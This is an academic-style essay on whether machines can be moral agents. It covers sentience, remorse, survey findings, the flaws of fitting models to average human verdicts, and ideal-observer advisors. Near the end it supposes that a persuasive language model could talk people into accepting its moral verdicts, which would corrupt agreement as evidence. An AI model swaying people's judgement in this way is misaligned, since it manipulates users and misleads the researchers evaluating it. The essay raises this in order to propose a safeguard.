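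She also gives a more practical argument. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. But vaccinating children makes them cry, so the programmer adds an exception, and the robot then goes wrong in the next case nobody foresaw. This is a good objection to that robot, but the fault doesn't come from a lack of feeling. A parent who cancels a vaccination because the child is crying relies on the same poor stand-in, despite knowing what pain is like.

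Véliz also discusses psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments and may be highly intelligent, yet lack guilt and sympathy. She takes this to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so their case may show that sentience isn't enough for moral agency either. It leaves open whether sentience is necessary.

As for the third premise, Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she can't prove that rocks feel nothing. She thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that algorithms feel.

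### Agents that reason without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team that gives a robot every ability a moral agent needs but cannot make it conscious. The robot has beliefs and desires, which Semler defines by what they do. Believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, doesn't feel like anything. The robot also has the concept of pain, because it knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It lacks only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

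The robot also responds to reasons. It notices that the quick route home would injure a bystander, counts that against it, and takes a longer one. If the facts had been different, it would have chosen differently. It also understands these reasons, in the sense that it can explain in its own words why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to a similar case. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler calls such beings "merely cognitive moral agents".

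Semler argues that moral agency requires action, moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons and moral understanding, none of which requires consciousness. An opponent can accept this account of the robot but reply that the list is incomplete. Véliz would add valuing. Semler answers that the robot can want other people to be well off, since a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Whether this answer succeeds depends largely on what "value" means. The robot can value something if that means being disposed to protect and promote it, but if valuing means caring as a parent cares about a child, it probably includes feeling.

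The two philosophers also disagree about how much experience someone needs to understand a harm. Véliz accepts that people can sympathise with a woman in labour without having given birth, but thinks they need some acquaintance with pain. Semler replies that ordinary sadness doesn't enable anyone to understand depression, and that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine its suffering. These examples show that people can understand a harm without having felt anything quite like it. But the people in these examples have all felt something, as Semler concedes, and the claim that a being with no experience at all could understand harm remains partly speculative.

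Gudmunsen (2023) tries to avoid this stalemate in *Artificial Moral Agency* by arguing that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people competently decide which non-human beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. This argument seems weak, because a concept can have conditions that its users cannot check. For example, people recognised gold for thousands of years before anyone could count the protons that make an atom gold.

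Gudmunsen still doubts that any existing program is a moral agent. On this view, a designed program may respond to moral reasons, but it typically does so by deferring to people's moral views, so it is neither autonomous nor responsible for what it does. A program trained to reproduce human verdicts would be a clear example. But children also take their first moral views from others, so the argument needs an account of how children outgrow this deference and why a program could not.

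### Whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases a different argument on a story. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists extremely accurately, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car, neither of whom seems foolish as Adam does.

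Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who can't hand it to someone else as they could an arithmetic problem. On this view, a decision belongs to someone in this way only if they could feel remorse for it. Sparrow concludes that machines don't make moral decisions, because they can't feel remorse.

The story supports the claim that Adam remains responsible. It is weaker evidence about the app, because much of the foolishness is in how Adam uses it. He would be just as shallow if he rang a wise aunt and did as she said without further thought. Sparrow would reply that the aunt offers something the app can't, because her life gives weight to her words, and a sentiment that is profound coming from her can be banal when printed on a tea towel. That helps explain whose advice people take seriously, but the sentiment may be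 true even on the tea towel.

Sparrow also draws on Gaita's view that compassion and clear-headedness are themselves forms of accuracy, as well as causes of reaching the right answer. Suppose Adam lets his father die because he wants the inheritance, while another son in the same position does so after grieving and thinking hard about the three strangers. A table of verdicts would record the same answer for both. If Gaita is right, Adam has still got something wrong, which can't be detected by comparing verdicts alone.

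In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) observes that critics such as Sparrow and Véliz don't always make clear what they are rejecting. They may mean that a machine can't be a full moral agent, or that it can't even be a "functionally moral system", a more limited kind of artificial moral agent. The arguments from feeling and remorse support only the first claim. A hospital could accept both arguments and still let a program rank its patients, as long as a person was accountable for the ranking.

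Véliz's main practical worry is that blaming the machine would let the people who designed and deployed it escape responsibility. She calls punishing a robot "mere staging". Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics likewise think responsibility for what machines do must always rest with a human being. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, they should be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond properly. An engineer could build that ability without deciding whether the robot deserves the blame.

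### Five views among ethics scholars

For *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, Andreia Martinho and three colleagues surveyed ethics scholars about whether and how to develop AMAs, whether AMAs have moral agency, and what role they will play in society. They used Q-methodology, in which participants typically rank a set of statements by how far they agree, and a statistical analysis then groups people with similar rankings. The researchers found five perspectives and named them as follows:

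- Machine Ethics: The Way Forward
- Ethical Verification: Safe and Sufficient
- Morally Uncertain Machines: Human Values to Avoid Moral Dystopia
- Human Exceptionalism: Machines Cannot Moralize
- Machine Objectivism: Machines as Superior Moral Agents

The method shows which combinations of opinions occur, but not how common each is in the profession. Véliz and Sparrow would fit under the fourth heading. The views under the third and fifth headings conflict over whether machines should follow human values or improve on human judgement.

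Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had given good enough reasons for building moral machines, as opposed to safe ones. One of their objections was that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a good deal, for instance that killing purely for fun is wrong, and broadly agree on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. They add that programs became expert at the board game Go although people struggle to write down what expert players know.

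The comparison with Go has the same weakness as Moor's comparison with chess, since a moral verdict can't be checked against a final score. What counts as a good verdict depends partly on one's ethical theory, and *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) points out that neither side of this exchange explicitly adopts an ethical theory.

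### Copying people's mistakes

Sparrow complains that work on moral machines often treats ethics as whatever most people believe, and answers that the history of slavery shows how wrong a majority can be. The argument against using human judgement as a target is that an artificial agent ought to judge well, but people share some errors, and a model that matches their average judgement will reproduce them.

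Averaging people's verdicts removes only the errors they don't share. Suppose 101 people vote on a case, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. A model fitted to the majority's verdicts would then be wrong more often than each individual.

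An agreement score can also put programs in the wrong order. Suppose people give the right verdict in 95 per cent of cases, each with two possible answers:

| Program | Right verdicts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every human verdict | 95% | 100% |
| Always right | 100% | 95% |
| As reliable as people, with unrelated errors | 95% | 90.5% |

The program that copies every error scores highest, and the perfect judge comes second. In practice, researchers can report only the last column.

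The ethicist Matthew Butkus wrote in 2020 that it is unclear whether artificial moral agents should emulate human cognition and decision-making, since human and machine cognition differ in many ways. Kanwal and colleagues' account of ethical theories as ways to allocate limited resources supports this doubt, because a machine with different limits may not need the shortcuts people use.

Gudmunsen goes further and wants artificial agents because they would differ from people. Every human viewpoint has the same human biases, so consulting more people to correct them is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". A program that always agreed with people could not correct those biases either. But a non-human viewpoint could also be wrong in ways that no person would be. Véliz cites the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is true, a clever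 machine's disagreement is only a reason to look at a case again.

### An advisor without passions

Giubilini and Savulescu, whose artificial moral advisor would apply a user's own principles, took their model from an older idea in ethics. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer", who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake and no passions, and is always consistent. On Firth's theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. The advisor is a more modest version, because its verdicts depend on what the user values. The case for it might go like this:

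1. People often fail to follow their own principles because they lack facts, have a stake in the outcome or are upset.
2. A program can gather more facts, and it has no stake and no moods.
3. So its advice will often fit a user's principles better than the user's own verdicts do.

The advisor should then match what Rosa would decide about the kidney patients if she were calm and well informed, which may not be what she decides today. When they disagree, either Rosa has made a mistake or the advisor has modelled her judgement wrongly, but an agreement score counts both as the advisor's errors. Rosa could sometimes tell which it was. If the advisor showed her that she had favoured a patient who shares her mother's name, she would probably withdraw the choice.

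Zack is a harder case because he spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in his own life he often put his family and friends first. An advisor that applied his published principles would probably tell the doctors to stop, since three lives outnumber one, but an advisor that learned from his conduct might tell them to continue if the patient were his son. Zack himself might not know whether favoring his family and friends reflects his values or is a lapse from them.

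Firth's list also poses a difficulty for machines, because it requires the observer to have no passions and yet to imagine everyone's situation vividly. Véliz would deny that anything can vividly imagine pain without having felt it. If she is right, a program would be dispassionate but would lack part of what the ideal observer is supposed to know.

### Partiality, emotion and flexibility

Critics of the dispassionate advisor can also deny that it is ideal. In their view, a good son gives his father's life more weight than a stranger's, someone who judges well feels compassion for the people involved, and good judgement adapts to circumstances. An agent without these qualities would therefore judge some cases worse than an ordinary person does.

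The point about partiality is convincing for Adam, since a son who treated his father as one life among four would strike most people as having missed something. But a transplant administrator who moved his own father up the waiting list would be corrupt, although he might love him just as much. Designers therefore have to decide which roles permit partiality, because removing every departure from impartiality would discard some of what is good in human judgement, and keeping them all would preserve its faults. A program can represent such a decision, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' did when they included a norm of putting loved ones first.

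Emotion and flexibility can also improve human judgement or distort it. Compassion for one patient can reveal a need that the file doesn't record, but it can lead people to neglect another patient whom nobody has met. People may change a verdict because they have learned a new fact or because they slept badly.

Semler gives a reason to prefer human judges that doesn't depend on the quality of their verdicts. Even if a merely cognitive agent were a genuine and competent moral agent, people might reasonably want a conscious one for decisions that involve relationships or certain kinds of responsibility. A human doctor, unlike an unconscious machine, can feel for the patient and can be wronged in turn.

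### Human verdicts as evidence

Anyone who calls a human verdict mistaken needs grounds for saying so, and those grounds are usually other human verdicts. People who came to see slavery as wrong listened to those who had been enslaved and relied on judgements they already made about cruelty, families and freedom, since they could not measure wrongness directly. A designer who ignored human judgement altogether could not tell whether a machine had made a moral discovery or had a fault in its code.

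This argument strongly supports treating human verdicts as evidence, but gives little reason to make their average the goal. Astronomers also depend on observations, but they discard those from a faulty telescope. Similarly, in Rawls's reflective equilibrium, any verdict may have to be revised or rejected if it conflicts with principles or other verdicts.

A better target than people's first answers might be the verdicts they keep after they have learned the facts, heard from those affected and compared similar cases. Measuring these verdicts would take much longer than recording first answers, and the two would differ, as they did for the interviewees who changed their minds while talking to Keswani and colleagues. A language model that writes persuasively could also persuade people to accept its verdict, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that the verdict was right. Researchers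 could reduce this risk by having people argue for both the program's verdict and the opposing one, without telling anyone which came from the program.
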